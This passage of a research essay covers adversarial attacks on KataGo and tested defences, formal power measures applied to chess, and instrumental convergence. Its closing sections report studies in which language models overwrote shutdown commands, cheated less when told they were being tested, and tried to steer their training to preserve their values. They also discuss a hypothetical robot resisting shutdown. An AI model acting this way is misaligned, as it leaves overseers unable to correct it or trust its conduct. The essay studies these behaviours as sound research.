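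The attacker won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, and 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. Even amateurs beat the attacker.

KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes how a human opponent sees the program play elsewhere on the board, often making the small, relaxed moves of a player who is far ahead. KataGo seems to give safety enough weight but to wrongly evaluate the ring as already safe, so a move to protect it appears wasted.

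Other programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, even though it predicted their moves as if they were KataGo. A player that loses to amateurs should almost never beat such programs, so even these low rates are notable. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Other people have since used the method to beat several more programs.

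### Counting around a loop

Wu proposed an explanation in a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, an earlier version of that essay. KataGo and the other programs used convolutional networks, in which each point mostly exchanges information with its immediate neighbours. To judge a long chain, such a network can pass a running count of liberties from stone to stone. For example, if a stone receives a count of three from the east and has one liberty of its own, it passes a count of four to the west.

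This works for a chain with two ends. In a ring, the message returns to its starting point, and the network counts the same liberties again unless it tracks which ones it has already counted. Leela Zero's 40 blocks, for example, allow a message to travel up to 80 points, so it could go round a ring of 20 stones four times. If the ring had five liberties, the count could reach 20.

In the comments on Du's post, Wu suggested that the same error with eyes would be even more serious. A ring with one eye would appear to have two, and groups with two eyes are safe in almost every training game, whatever surrounds them. This would explain KataGo's extreme confidence better than an inflated liberty count would. KataGo also receives information about liberties as input, which is another reason to suspect that it miscounts eyes rather than liberties.

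Wu was more than 70% confident that this account is broadly right. The best evidence is that editing a position to break the ring usually removes the mistake, even if the inner group remains surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differ by a single stone, which completes the ring in one of them. KataGo's activations diverged strongly in a few channels of layer 26 but not in the layer before. Training KataGo on circular positions changed the same channels in a similar way. The researchers did not alter those channels directly, so the channels' role remains a plausible guess.

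Such a mistake can persist through training because large rings are rare. Wu estimated that a large ring that is not already safe for other reasons occurs in fewer than one in 1,000 natural games. A method that fails only on such rings adds almost nothing to the network's training loss, and a correct method would be harder to learn.

Rings also break a common rule of thumb about eyes. An eye is usually false, meaning it will not protect the group in the end, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu gives the example of the "two-headed dragon", a looped group kept alive by two eyes that look false. People find this shape confusing too, but usually understand it after one explanation.

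### Three attempts at a defence

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to remove the weakness. They judged each defence by training a new attacker against the defended program.

KataGo's developers had already tried the most direct remedy. From December 2022, they started a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions that contained rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but when the researchers trained it further, it learned to build rings of a slightly different shape and began to win again.

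For a more thorough defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the attackers it had trained against nearly every time, but the attacker from the final round still won often.

The third defence tested part of Wu's explanation by replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which lets every point exchange information with every other point in a single layer. The new network was trained entirely by self-play and, with enough search, reached the level of top human players. It was still vulnerable, which suggests that passing information between neighbouring points was not the whole problem.

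| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| Trained on rings, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on rings, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Trained on rings, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

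The rows involve different attackers, so they cannot be used to rank the defences. The higher figure for May 2024, for example, comes from a new attacker that builds larger rings, and does not mean that KataGo had weakened. Every defended program still lost a large share of its games to an opponent that plays Go badly.

The defences did make attacks harder. Another new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing that had gone into the nine-round program, won 81% of games when that program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues point out that defending against any one fixed attacker takes little computing. But learning to handle one kind of ring helps the network surprisingly little with the next, even though humans see only slight differences between the kinds and find them all about equally easy to defend against.

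The transformer result shows that the mistake does not require convolutions. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program meets only an opponent with the same blind spots. That fits the other half of Wu's explanation, the shortage of examples. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, Wu notes that fights over rings can differ in the size of the ring, the size of its eye, whether the inner group is alive and how many liberties each group has, among other things. Self-play explores the ordinary versions of these fights thoroughly, but what the network learns from them does not carry over well to rings.

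### What search can correct

Increasing KataGo's search from 4,096 to 10 million positions per move, about 2,400 times as many, reduced the original attacker's win rate only from 97% to 72%. The 72% figure comes from just 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Searching 10 million positions takes KataGo more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

Search corrected Leela's missed sacrifices in chess much more easily, because the value head usually rated the position as winning as soon as the search tried the right move. In a Go game with a ring, the estimate stays wrong at almost every position before the capture, which may be dozens of moves away. The search has to get close to the capture before the estimate shows any danger.

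Another flaw in KataGo supports this explanation. One attacker that Tseng and colleagues trained gets KataGo to give up two stones in order to capture one in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the return capture. KataGo's input marks the moves this rule forbids, but according to Wu, the network's predictions in these positions stay the same when the rule changes. The same arrangement of stones is usually harmless, so the network seems to have learned to ignore the exception. The attacker won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but it did worse than the ring-building attackers against deeper search. Wu attributes this to the mistake becoming apparent after only two or three moves.

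KataGo's estimate of a group's safety therefore holds for the kinds of group that appeared in its training games. Chess960 also presented a network with unfamiliar positions, but the loss of strength was moderate and spread over whole games. In KataGo's case, the estimate is completely wrong but as confident as ever, and a hostile opponent can produce the unfamiliar shape at will.

### Go programs in 2025 and 2026

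Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), combined convolutional and transformer blocks in one network. On 24 recorded games by the original attacker, their measure of how likely an attack was to succeed fell from 70% with a purely convolutional network to 24% with the combined one. Accuracy on ladders rose from 59% to 80%. But recorded games can't show how the network would do against a new attacker trained to beat it. The defences that Tseng and colleagues tested also handled old attacks well, and failed only when someone trained a new attacker against them.

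KataGo has continued to train on circular positions. In the interview with Go Magic, Wu says it now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but he considers the underlying problem unsolved. There are too many combinations of ring, eye and liberties to cover by adding examples, so training will always leave some for an attacker to find.

KataGo has since released transformer networks. The analysis service AI Sensei reports in *Transformers are here* that they are significantly stronger at about the same speed and misread complicated fights less often. This is encouraging for ordinary play, but the earlier transformer also played well and still lost to rings. Testing whether the new networks are safer would require training a new attacker against them.

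In 2026, the world's leading player, Shin Jinseo, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match with a two-stone handicap, an advantage of about 18 points, without relying on rings. In Lantz's *Go Lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse argues that Shin calculated sequences of moves at least as well as KataGo in all three games. Morse says Shin could foresee two quite different outcomes that each left him several points ahead but, unlike KataGo, could not tell which was better. This is one teacher's opinion of three games, and KataGo played without its special settings for handicap games. If Morse is right, KataGo's main advantage over people is the same learned judgement that fails when a group forms a ring.

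## Do formal definitions of power describe mobility and material?

AlphaZero, Leela and KataGo each learned what helps to win one game. To call a network's valuation of mobility a preference for power, we need a definition of power that doesn't depend on any particular goal. The two best known of the several that theorists have proposed are POWER and empowerment, which both increase when an agent has more options. They give sensible results for a single piece on an empty board but fit a real game of chess much less well.

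### How well an agent could do, whatever it wanted

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from a Markov decision process. This is a set of states, a set of actions, and rules that give the probability of each next state. The agent collects a reward in every state it visits. Their measure is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · average over R of [V*(s, γ, R) − R(s)]

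Here s is the agent's current state. R is a reward function, which gives every state a number and stands for one possible goal. The average runs over a chosen distribution of reward functions. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now. V* is the total discounted reward that an optimal agent with goal R can expect from s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect.

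The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the discounted total into a reward per step. An agent that gets 0.8 at every step after the current one has a discounted total of 0.8·γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying this by the factor gives 0.8.

Suppose an agent can move to any of n places and then has to stay there. Each place has an independent reward, equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. An optimal agent goes to the best place, so its POWER is the expected highest of n draws. As in a one-move search with random evaluations, this average is

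∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = n/(n + 1),

because all n draws fall below x with probability xⁿ.

A knight has two moves in the corner of an empty board and eight in the centre. If it could move only once, its POWER would be 0.67 in the corner and 0.89 in the centre. Each further option adds less POWER than the one before. The third adds 0.083 and the ninth adds 0.011.

Shannon's mobility term has no such diminishing returns. Six extra moves add 0.6 pawns whether the player had two moves before or 32, while POWER rises by 0.22 in the first case and by 0.005 in the second. The results of Slater's master games seem closer to Shannon's linear term, since average results rose almost linearly with the difference in mobility. But Slater compared the two players' mobility, so the figures don't directly show how the value of an extra move changes as one player gains more of them.

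### What the theorems prove

Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states, so their theorems do not assume uniform rewards. Suppose an agent can go left to ending A, or go right and then choose between B and C. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three endings in six ways. A gets the highest reward in two of them, so going left is best in two cases and going right is best in four. These counts are the same for any three different rewards.

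One action offers at least as many options as another if, after relabelling the states, its possible futures include a copy of the other's. Turner and colleagues prove that, if the agent can reach these futures only through the two actions, the first action is optimal in at least as many of the rearrangements as the second. They similarly prove that states with more options have at least as much POWER in most rearrangements.

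Another theorem concerns agents that care only about their long-run average reward. They tend to avoid any single state they could never leave, provided they could settle in others. In the video game Pac-Man, "game over" is a single such state, while staying alive leads to thousands of others, so most reward functions favour staying alive. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli showed that this tendency strengthens as the number of alternatives grows. In a small example with one dead end and three other places to stay, at least three quarters of the rearrangements of the rewards favour avoiding the dead end, whereas the earlier theorem guaranteed only half.

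All of this applies to optimal agents that can see the whole state, in worlds with a finite number of states. Even there, heading for the state with more POWER is not always best. Turner and colleagues give an example in which it is a detour for most reward functions.

### Counting options in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. It measures how much influence an agent's actions have on what happens next, without mentioning rewards:

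empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

The mutual information I(A; S′) is how much information, in bits, the resulting state S′ gives about the agent's actions A. Empowerment is the maximum of I(A; S′) over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, written p(a). In a deterministic world, this equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach in a given number of steps. On an otherwise empty board, a knight that moves once can reach two squares from the corner and eight from the centre, so its empowerment is 1 bit and 3 bits respectively.

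These are the values for single pieces on an empty board, looking one move ahead:

| Piece | Moves | Shannon's mobility term (pawns) | Empowerment (bits) | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight in the corner | 2 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Knight in the centre | 8 | 0.8 | 3.00 | 0.89 |
| Bishop in the centre | 13 | 1.3 | 3.70 | 0.93 |
| Rook anywhere | 14 | 1.4 | 3.81 | 0.93 |
| Queen in the centre | 27 | 2.7 | 4.75 | 0.96 |

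All three measures rank the pieces in the same order because they depend only on the number of moves, but the gaps between pieces differ from one measure to another. A central queen has about 8% more POWER than a central knight, although chess players value a queen at three knights.

Looking further ahead makes the fit worse, because the measure then rates a knight as equal to a queen and better than a bishop. If a knight, rook or queen can make any number of moves and stop at any point, it can reach all 64 squares, which gives it 6 bits. A bishop has only 5 bits because it can reach only the 32 squares of its own colour.

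POWER has the same problem when the agent is patient. Turner and colleagues prove that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, two states that can reach each other in one step differ in POWER by at most 1 − γ. A knight needs two moves to get from the corner to a central square, so with γ = 0.99 the central square's POWER is at most 0.02 higher than the corner's. Harris, who measured POWER in simulated mazes with Simon Suo, found a similar pattern. Every junction had high POWER for a short-sighted agent, but for a far-sighted one POWER was concentrated in a few places near the centre of the maze. In chess, the queen's advantage over the knight is largely speed, which matters because the opponent also moves.

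Material fits these definitions better than mobility does, because captures are permanent. A badly placed knight can return to the centre, but a player who loses a rook can replace it only by promoting a pawn. Before the loss, the game could end with or without the rook on the board. Afterwards, most of the final positions that include the rook are unreachable, however long the game continues.

Over a long horizon, the values of pieces also roughly add up, as they do in Shannon's formula. A rook and a knight can stand on two different squares in 64 × 63 = 4,032 ways, which is 11.98 bits, almost exactly the 12 bits they have separately at 6 bits each. But a queen and a knight also have 11.98 bits, so the measure supports adding up pieces without giving them sensible weights.

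### When there is only one goal

POWER depends on the distribution of goals, and in chess there are two obvious choices, neither of which works well.

One option is to give all the weight to winning. If every won final position has a reward of 1 and everything else has 0, then POWER, for γ close to 1, is the chance of winning with optimal play. A mobile position then has high POWER only if it is likely to lead to a win. A compiled valuation already estimates that chance, so the power-seeking reading would add nothing.

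The other choice is to spread the rewards over all possible final positions. Checkmate then rates poorly, because it ends the game and leaves the player with a single outcome. Suppose a player can either give checkmate at once or play on and choose freely among nine other final positions. With independent random rewards, checkmate is best for only one goal in ten. A network trained to win gives the mating move the highest possible value, so its evaluation conflicts with this version of POWER when checkmate is available.

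Harris points out that agents don't accumulate POWER indefinitely. They gather it while it is useful and then use it up pursuing their final goal, so an agent that pursued one goal to the end would finish with none. AlphaZero's sacrifices fit this description, since it gives up pieces to win. But if gaining material counts as gathering POWER and losing material counts as using it, almost any game fits. The idea is testable only if it predicts when a player should switch from gathering POWER to using it.

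### When an opponent makes half the moves

A Markov decision process has only one agent, so applying POWER to chess requires treating the opponent as part of the environment and fixing how it plays. The result depends heavily on how the opponent is assumed to play.

Suppose a player has n moves, the opponent has m replies to each, and every resulting position has an independent random value between 0 and 1. The opponent always picks the reply that is worst for the player. The player's best move is then worth, on average,

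1 − (m/(m + 1)) · (2m/(2m + 1)) · … · (nm/(nm + 1)).

| Player's moves | 1 reply to each | 2 replies to each | 8 replies to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.28 |

The first column repeats the values for the knight, since an opponent with one legal reply has no choice. Relative to the table's top right cell, six more moves for the player add 0.12, while six fewer replies for the opponent add 0.30. Shannon's formula weights the two equally, but in this model restricting the opponent counts for more, which is at least in the spirit of AlphaZero's games. However, the opponent also moves last in this model, which makes its replies especially important.

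The same mathematics describes a chess program that searches with random evaluations, like the version of Stockfish that ubdip tested. Beal and Smith (1994) found that such a program plays at random when it looks one move ahead, but gets stronger rapidly as it searches deeper. Levene and Fenner partly explain why in *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees*. They define one move as dominating another if it leaves the opponent no more choices, and the player no fewer, at every later turn. They prove that a search with random scores is at least as likely to choose the dominating move as the other, and more likely if the numbers of choices differ anywhere.

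Since each set of random scores acts as a random goal, this result is close to a two-player version of Turner and colleagues' theorem. It shows which moves the search tends to choose, but not that those moves are good. To conclude that, Levene and Fenner have to assume that limiting the opponent's choices and preserving one's own helps in the game. They also assume that, after a given first move, all positions the same number of moves ahead offer the same number of choices.

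The theorem does not cover moves that give both players more choices. In one of Levene and Fenner's examples, move a leaves the opponent two replies and then gives the player three moves, while move b leaves one reply and then two moves. If the random scores can only be 1 or 2, a comes out best 82.4% of the time and b 80.9%, with ties counted for both. If the scores can also be 3, with the same positions and choices, b comes out best more often, at 73.2% to 69.5% for a.

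The preferred move can also depend on how far the program looks ahead. In *The phenomenon of decision oscillation*, Levene and Fenner (2023) study two moves that each lead to positions with a constant number of choices for both players. Under reasonable assumptions, the search can prefer one move at odd depths and the other at even depths, so there is no single answer to which move keeps more useful options.

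David Xu drew a much broader conclusion from the experiments with random evaluations, arguing that having more legal moves is useful whatever the goal, in chess and in all games like it. Xu's example was a variant in which players try to get themselves checkmated. Xu said the first half of such a game looks much like ordinary chess, because a player needs a dominant position before forcing the opponent to do anything. Harris credits Xu's comment with inspiring the work with Suo.

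This is plausible for that variant, and the king-advancing Stockfish may have worked in a similar way. But the general claim has exceptions, both in antichess, where having no legal moves wins, and in ordinary chess.

### Zugzwang and the harmful extra move

Chess players have to move on their turn, even in zugzwang, where every available move makes their position worse and they would rather pass. Suppose White has a king on f5 and a pawn on e4, and Black has a king on d4 and a pawn on e5. Each king guards its own pawn and attacks the other. The pawns block each other, so only the kings can move, and whoever has to move loses their pawn and then the game.

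Each player would have five legal moves if it were their turn. Measured one move ahead, both have a POWER of 5/6, or 0.83, and an empowerment of 2.3 bits. Material and mobility are equal, so Shannon's formula gives zero, but the game's result depends entirely on whose turn it is.

In zugzwang, a player can have many legal moves but no good one. Sometimes a player even loses because of having more material and mobility. A king and two knights cannot force checkmate against a lone king, because the defender can escape into stalemate. If the defender also has a pawn, the knights can sometimes force mate, because the pawn gives the defender a legal move in a position that would otherwise be stalemate.

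In Turner and colleagues' framework, an extra action never hurts an optimal agent, because the agent can ignore it. The defender with the pawn can't ignore the pawn's move, because a draw by stalemate requires that the player have no legal move. The pawn therefore changes the result of the game as well as adding an option.

Another problem with empowerment is that it counts useless moves. If a queen moves to a square where a pawn captures it, the move still counts in full because the resulting board shows where the queen went. Stockfish's handwritten mobility term left such squares out.

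### POWER with two agents

Harris and Suo extended POWER to two agents, which they describe as a human and an AI. They assume that the AI learns so much faster that the human's way of playing stays fixed while the AI finds the best response to it. The definition averages over the goals each agent might have.

In experiments on grids, agents with unrelated final goals tended to compete over the same useful positions. In one case, the AI could trap the other agent in a dead-end corridor, but only by standing at the entrance and giving up some of its own options. It preferred to keep its options, but the positions from which it could set the trap still had higher POWER for it. This resembles a chess player who values being able to restrict the opponent and has to decide what to give up to do so.

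Harris acknowledges that the definition is of little use for describing chess between equals. It would describe a person playing against a vastly superior engine that had already worked out the best response to that person's play. In a normal game, both players can adapt to each other, and each player's best move depends on what the other will do.

Harris suggested an easier case in which one player chooses legal moves at random and the other has a range of goals concerning material. Harris suspects that positions with high POWER would then often have high mobility. With a random opponent, the game becomes an ordinary Markov decision process, so the definition applies without difficulty. But a random opponent seldom punishes a badly placed piece or exploits zugzwang, so this case leaves out much of what makes mobility useful or useless in real games.

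### Positions that power cannot rank

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks whether any definition of power could rank all situations without more information about the agent's goals. Tarsney models a situation as a set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes), from which the agent picks the one with the highest expected utility. The agent's goal is drawn at random, with no outcome favored in advance and every pattern of preferences possible except indifference between all outcomes.

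Tarsney defines four ways in which situation A can give an agent more power than situation B:

| What A offers compared with B | How often an agent with a random goal picks A |
|---|---|
| All of B's lotteries and some others | More often than B |
| All of B's lotteries, with room to improve on each in every direction | Almost always |
| A relabelled copy of B's lotteries and some others | At least as often as B |
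| A relabelled copy, with room to improve on each in every direction | More often than B |

These results show that options can be useful, but the first two conditions are very demanding. Tarsney points out that most choices open some possibilities and close others. Every pawn move in chess does this, since pawns can't move backward.

Tarsney then proves that no complete ranking can work. The proof fits chess because it needs at least three outcomes, and chess has a win, a draw and a loss. Suppose a player in position A can rule out any one result, leaving the other two equally likely. In position B, the player can raise the probability of any one result to 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others.

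A player who needs only a draw to win a tournament should choose A, where they can be certain of avoiding a loss, over B, where the chance of avoiding one is 80%. A player who must win should choose B, where the chance of winning is 60%, over A, where it is 50%. So neither position gives more power in general. Levene and Fenner's two moves swapped rank for a related reason. Adding a third possible score changed which kind of choice was more useful.

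Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent can do better than that, whatever it wants, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. A player with a queen against a lone king is close to absolute power but cannot choose to be checkmated, because a lone king can't give checkmate. Most chess positions are far from absolute power, and the definitions are least useful there for determining which player has more power.

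### What counting goals leaves out

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) argues against using these theorems to predict that AI systems will seize power. Two of its objections also matter for chess.

Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding dead ends, but they only conjecture that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad replies that this conjecture needs its own argument. In chess, too, one would have to show separately that keeping options open means keeping material, but in AlphaZero's rook sacrifice, White gave up a rook for a knight and still had almost as many moves.

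The other objection is about what counts as an option. Thorstad imagines replacing the dead end in one of Turner and colleagues' examples with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave. The agent does only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most rearrangements of the rewards favour entering it.

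A defender of the theorem can answer that a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same. But then the number of states is no longer decisive, and the original argument about dead ends loses its force. If the defender instead accepts the conclusion, then offering agents a Dreamland is an easy way to keep them harmless.

A completely blocked chess position can be a kind of Dreamland, because a player may be able to shuffle a king and a rook through hundreds of arrangements that make no difference to the result. When rewards are drawn at random, each arrangement counts as a separate possible goal. A chess player would count them all as one option, but only because the player knows the goal is to win.

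Tarsney's first definition avoids this problem because it compares sets of lotteries over the same outcomes without relabelling them, but as a result it ranks very few positions.

Turner and colleagues partly answer Thorstad by presenting their counts as a guide for someone who knows nothing about the reward function. They acknowledge that designers usually do know something about it, because they try to specify a good one. Thorstad's main point still holds for chess, because the reward is known exactly and nobody needs to estimate what an agent with an unknown goal would do.

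Turner and colleagues also limit their theorems to optimal policies. They note that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, but expect their main conclusions to carry over. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. Turner has since warned against treating reward functions as if they specified a trained system's goals, because reward only shapes what the system learns to compute. For example, an optimal player rewarded for winning would take every forced win, but Leela's policy head sometimes prefers a safe move that loses.

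### A test with solved endgames

Chess endgames with few pieces would allow a direct test. With four pieces on the board, there are at most 64⁴ × 2 positions (about 34 million), counting whose turn it is. A computer can solve such a game exactly and could solve it again for each new goal.

The experiment would need a varied set of goals, such as winning, getting checkmated, reaching stalemate or driving a king into a particular corner, along with random rewards for final positions. For each goal, the researchers would calculate how well an optimal player could do from each position against three opponents. One would move at random, one would play ordinary chess, and one would always try to stop the player from achieving the goal. Averaging the results over the goals would give each position a POWER value for each opponent.

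Mobility would have to predict this average among positions with the same material and the same result under ordinary chess. Otherwise, a correlation could be entirely due to mobility helping a player win. The goals also should not all concern material, as they do in Harris's suggestion, because capturing pieces is already part of a goal of having more pieces.

The researchers could then test a network trained only to win. They would find positions where the chance of winning and POWER diverge, such as zugzwang and positions with an immediate checkmate, and check which one the network's internal mobility signal tracks. If it tracks the chance of winning, the signal is a valuation for one goal, even if it closely resembles POWER in other positions.

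Harris has released POWERplay, an open-source toolkit for estimating POWER, a measure of how useful a state is to an agent with an unknown goal. Harris and Suo estimated POWER in grids and mazes. Nobody seems to have calculated it for chess positions or compared it with the activations of a chess network.

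## From control of a board to power in the world

One of the first detailed arguments for instrumental convergence used an imaginary chess-playing robot as its example. The robot differed from AlphaZero in ways that affect how much we can learn about power-seeking by studying chess networks. Language models with access to a computer resemble the robot more closely, and several groups have tested what these models do when told to win at chess.

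### A robot that would resist shutdown

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk, predicts that a carelessly designed chess robot would resist being unplugged, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. It would not need to be hostile to do this. A robot that is switched off plays no chess, so shutdown is a very bad outcome by its own standards, and space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, including chess. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that the robot would also resist being changed to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

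The argument applies to a robot of any internal design, such as a neural network or a theorem prover. It assumes that the robot acts in the world, predicts the effects of its actions and can change its own software or hardware. It also assumes that the robot comes to behave as if it were maximising a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. Omohundro justifies this last assumption by arguing that other patterns of preference waste resources. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever without ending up better off.

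In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) argued in one sentence that a robot whose goal is to play good chess would protect itself, and complained that very smart people still disputed this. The argument holds for a robot with that goal, but much depends on whether the goal includes future games.

Suppose a robot plays ten games a day, wins nine of them and could run for another 100 days. If its utility is the total number of wins, shutting it down tonight lowers that utility by 900, but if its utility is the result of the current game, shutting it down after that game doesn't change its utility. AlphaZero's training resembles the second case, since no training target depends on how many games the program will play. Even if a network formed a goal that matched its training exactly, the goal would give it no reason to stay on between games.

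### What chess networks add to the argument

Omohundro's chess robot reasons that being shut down would stop it from winning games. Chess networks suggest that an agent could also come to pursue resources without such reasoning, by learning to value them directly, as AlphaZero seems to have done with pieces and their activity. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with many real tasks, much as queens and open lines help with checkmate. An agent trained on enough of those tasks might learn to value these resources in the same way, and might keep pursuing them even when they no longer help, as Leela does when it plays a safe move instead of a winning sacrifice.

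Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. When they put it in an environment with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. The agent had learned to pursue keys for their own sake, even though they had only been useful for opening chests.

Thorstad thinks such examples rely on very simple systems. A language model can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake, as GPT-4o did when Thorstad asked. This is fair evidence of understanding but weaker evidence about behaviour, because a model may describe the sensible action and still act differently when its score depends on it.

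### Why power-seeking may stay on the board

AlphaZero's network has no input that could indicate that an operator is about to stop the program, and no output that could prevent it. Its training also never compares games in which it controlled its hardware with games in which it did not, so it could not learn that such control is useful. Chess programs have been superhuman for decades with no sign of behavior aimed at controlling their computers or operators.

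*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, takes this argument further. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers defined, so it is impossible by definition for the program to pursue that goal outside the space, however much computing power it has.

A program running on a physical computer can, however, have effects that its definition leaves out. A search uses memory, and a computer that runs short of memory may close other programs to free some. If an engine played better after this happened, training could in principle favour whatever style of search caused it. The engine would then gain memory without representing the programs that were closed. This is only a thought experiment, and the benefit might be far too small to affect training. In documented cases,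 game-playing networks found loopholes through legal moves. For example, the Go program that led KataGo to pass too early exploited the scoring rules without affecting anything outside the game.

The good behaviour of chess engines is weak evidence about how other systems will behave. A network that cannot detect or influence its operators would not interfere with them, whether or not its learned values were of a dangerous kind.

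The LessWrong post *o1 is a bad idea* discusses OpenAI's o1, an early language model that learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In the comments, one participant found chess reassuring because AI had long been superhuman at it and the game gave very little incentive for strong instrumental convergence. Another replied that chess is a bounded mathematical universe in which instrumental convergence stays contained, so chess programs gain power in our world only by being good to play with. Language models deal with much more of the world, so the effects would not stay contained if they became as good at finding useful means there as chess programs are on the board.

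The first participant agreed that chess was an extreme case and expected systems trained on realistic tasks to seek some resources. But the participant thought these systems' goals would stay close to the training task unless training substantially rewarded seeking power more widely.

This disagreement is partly about how often a system gets feedback. A system has little room to discover means that nobody intended if people or programs score every step, and much more if it learns only whether it succeeded at the end, as in chess. The second participant thought o1 was moving towards the chess end of this range. The first replied that training with a single reward after a year or more of work would need too much time and computing to compete with other methods. That is plausible for tasks that long, but it doesn't rule out training this way on tasks that take hours or days, which are long enough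 for extra computing power or access to be useful.

### What the analogy needs

A chess network's valuation of material or mobility could count as a small version of power-seeking in the world only if several claims were true, and each claim needs different evidence.

| Feature | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| A value on means | Changing the internal signal for a resource changes the system's choices, even where the resource no longer helps |
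| Generality across goals | Systems trained separately for very different goals learn to value the same resource |
| Transfer to new domains | A system that learned the value in one domain pursues similar resources in another before any training there |
| A model of itself and others | The system acts differently when facts about its own situation or its operators' plans change |
| Persistence against correction | The system acts to prevent changes to its goals or operation, even at a cost to its task |

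Leela comes closest to meeting the first condition, because when researchers changed its preference for safe moves, it found many of the wins it had missed. But that preference was more about short-term threats than resources.

It is harder to show that this generalizes across goals. The value of material, at least, depends on the goal, as antichess shows. Thorstad also distinguishes three claims that are easy to confuse: that some means are useful for many goals, that many agents would pursue them, and that agents would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. By contrast, if taking a piece helps a chess engine win, nothing else in its training counts against taking it. Evidence from chess may therefore overstate how readily other agents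 would pursue whatever is useful to them.

A defender of the analogy can reply that an AI system's other concerns would also have to come from training, and might be weaker than a person's. Tarsney makes the related point that if agents with most possible goals have some reason to seek power, developers cannot be very sure before release that training has removed the tendency. But Tarsney also thinks it is unclear whether the tendency will be hard to remove.

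Chess networks provide no evidence of transfer to other domains. Even within chess, their evaluations become less accurate when the starting position changes, and a network whose input is a chessboard cannot represent money or computing power. A better test would be to train one model on several games in which some resource helps, then give it a new game where a similar resource is available but useless. If the model still collected the resource at first, it would have learned something more general than the value of a particular piece.

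Leela computes its opponent's likely replies, which is a limited model of another player, but it has no information about itself as a program. Some language models seem to take their own situation into account. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude models on a task where they could cheat. When the prompt began by stating that the test measured agents' behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The statement may only have reminded the newer model to behave well, but the model would still have been responding to information about its own circumstances.

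To persist against correction, a system must act to obstruct it, not just be hard to retrain. KataGo kept losing to new ring-building attackers after extra training, but it did nothing to obstruct that training. Shutdown experiments with language models are more relevant. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes one in which models received a request to shut down while working through a series of maths problems. They sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even after explicit instructions not to. Yet a model might do this just to finish the problems. Repeating the test after the last problem, when shutdown could no longer affect the task, would help to show whether the models were resisting shutdown itself.

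Recent language models can also reason about how training will change them. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 tried to steer its training to preserve its values, while GLM-5.3 reasoned that training must not reinforce resistance to shutdown. Claude's behavior resembles that of Omohundro's robot protecting its goal, but GLM-5.3 used the same kind of reasoning to argue for accepting correction.

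### Language models told to win at chess

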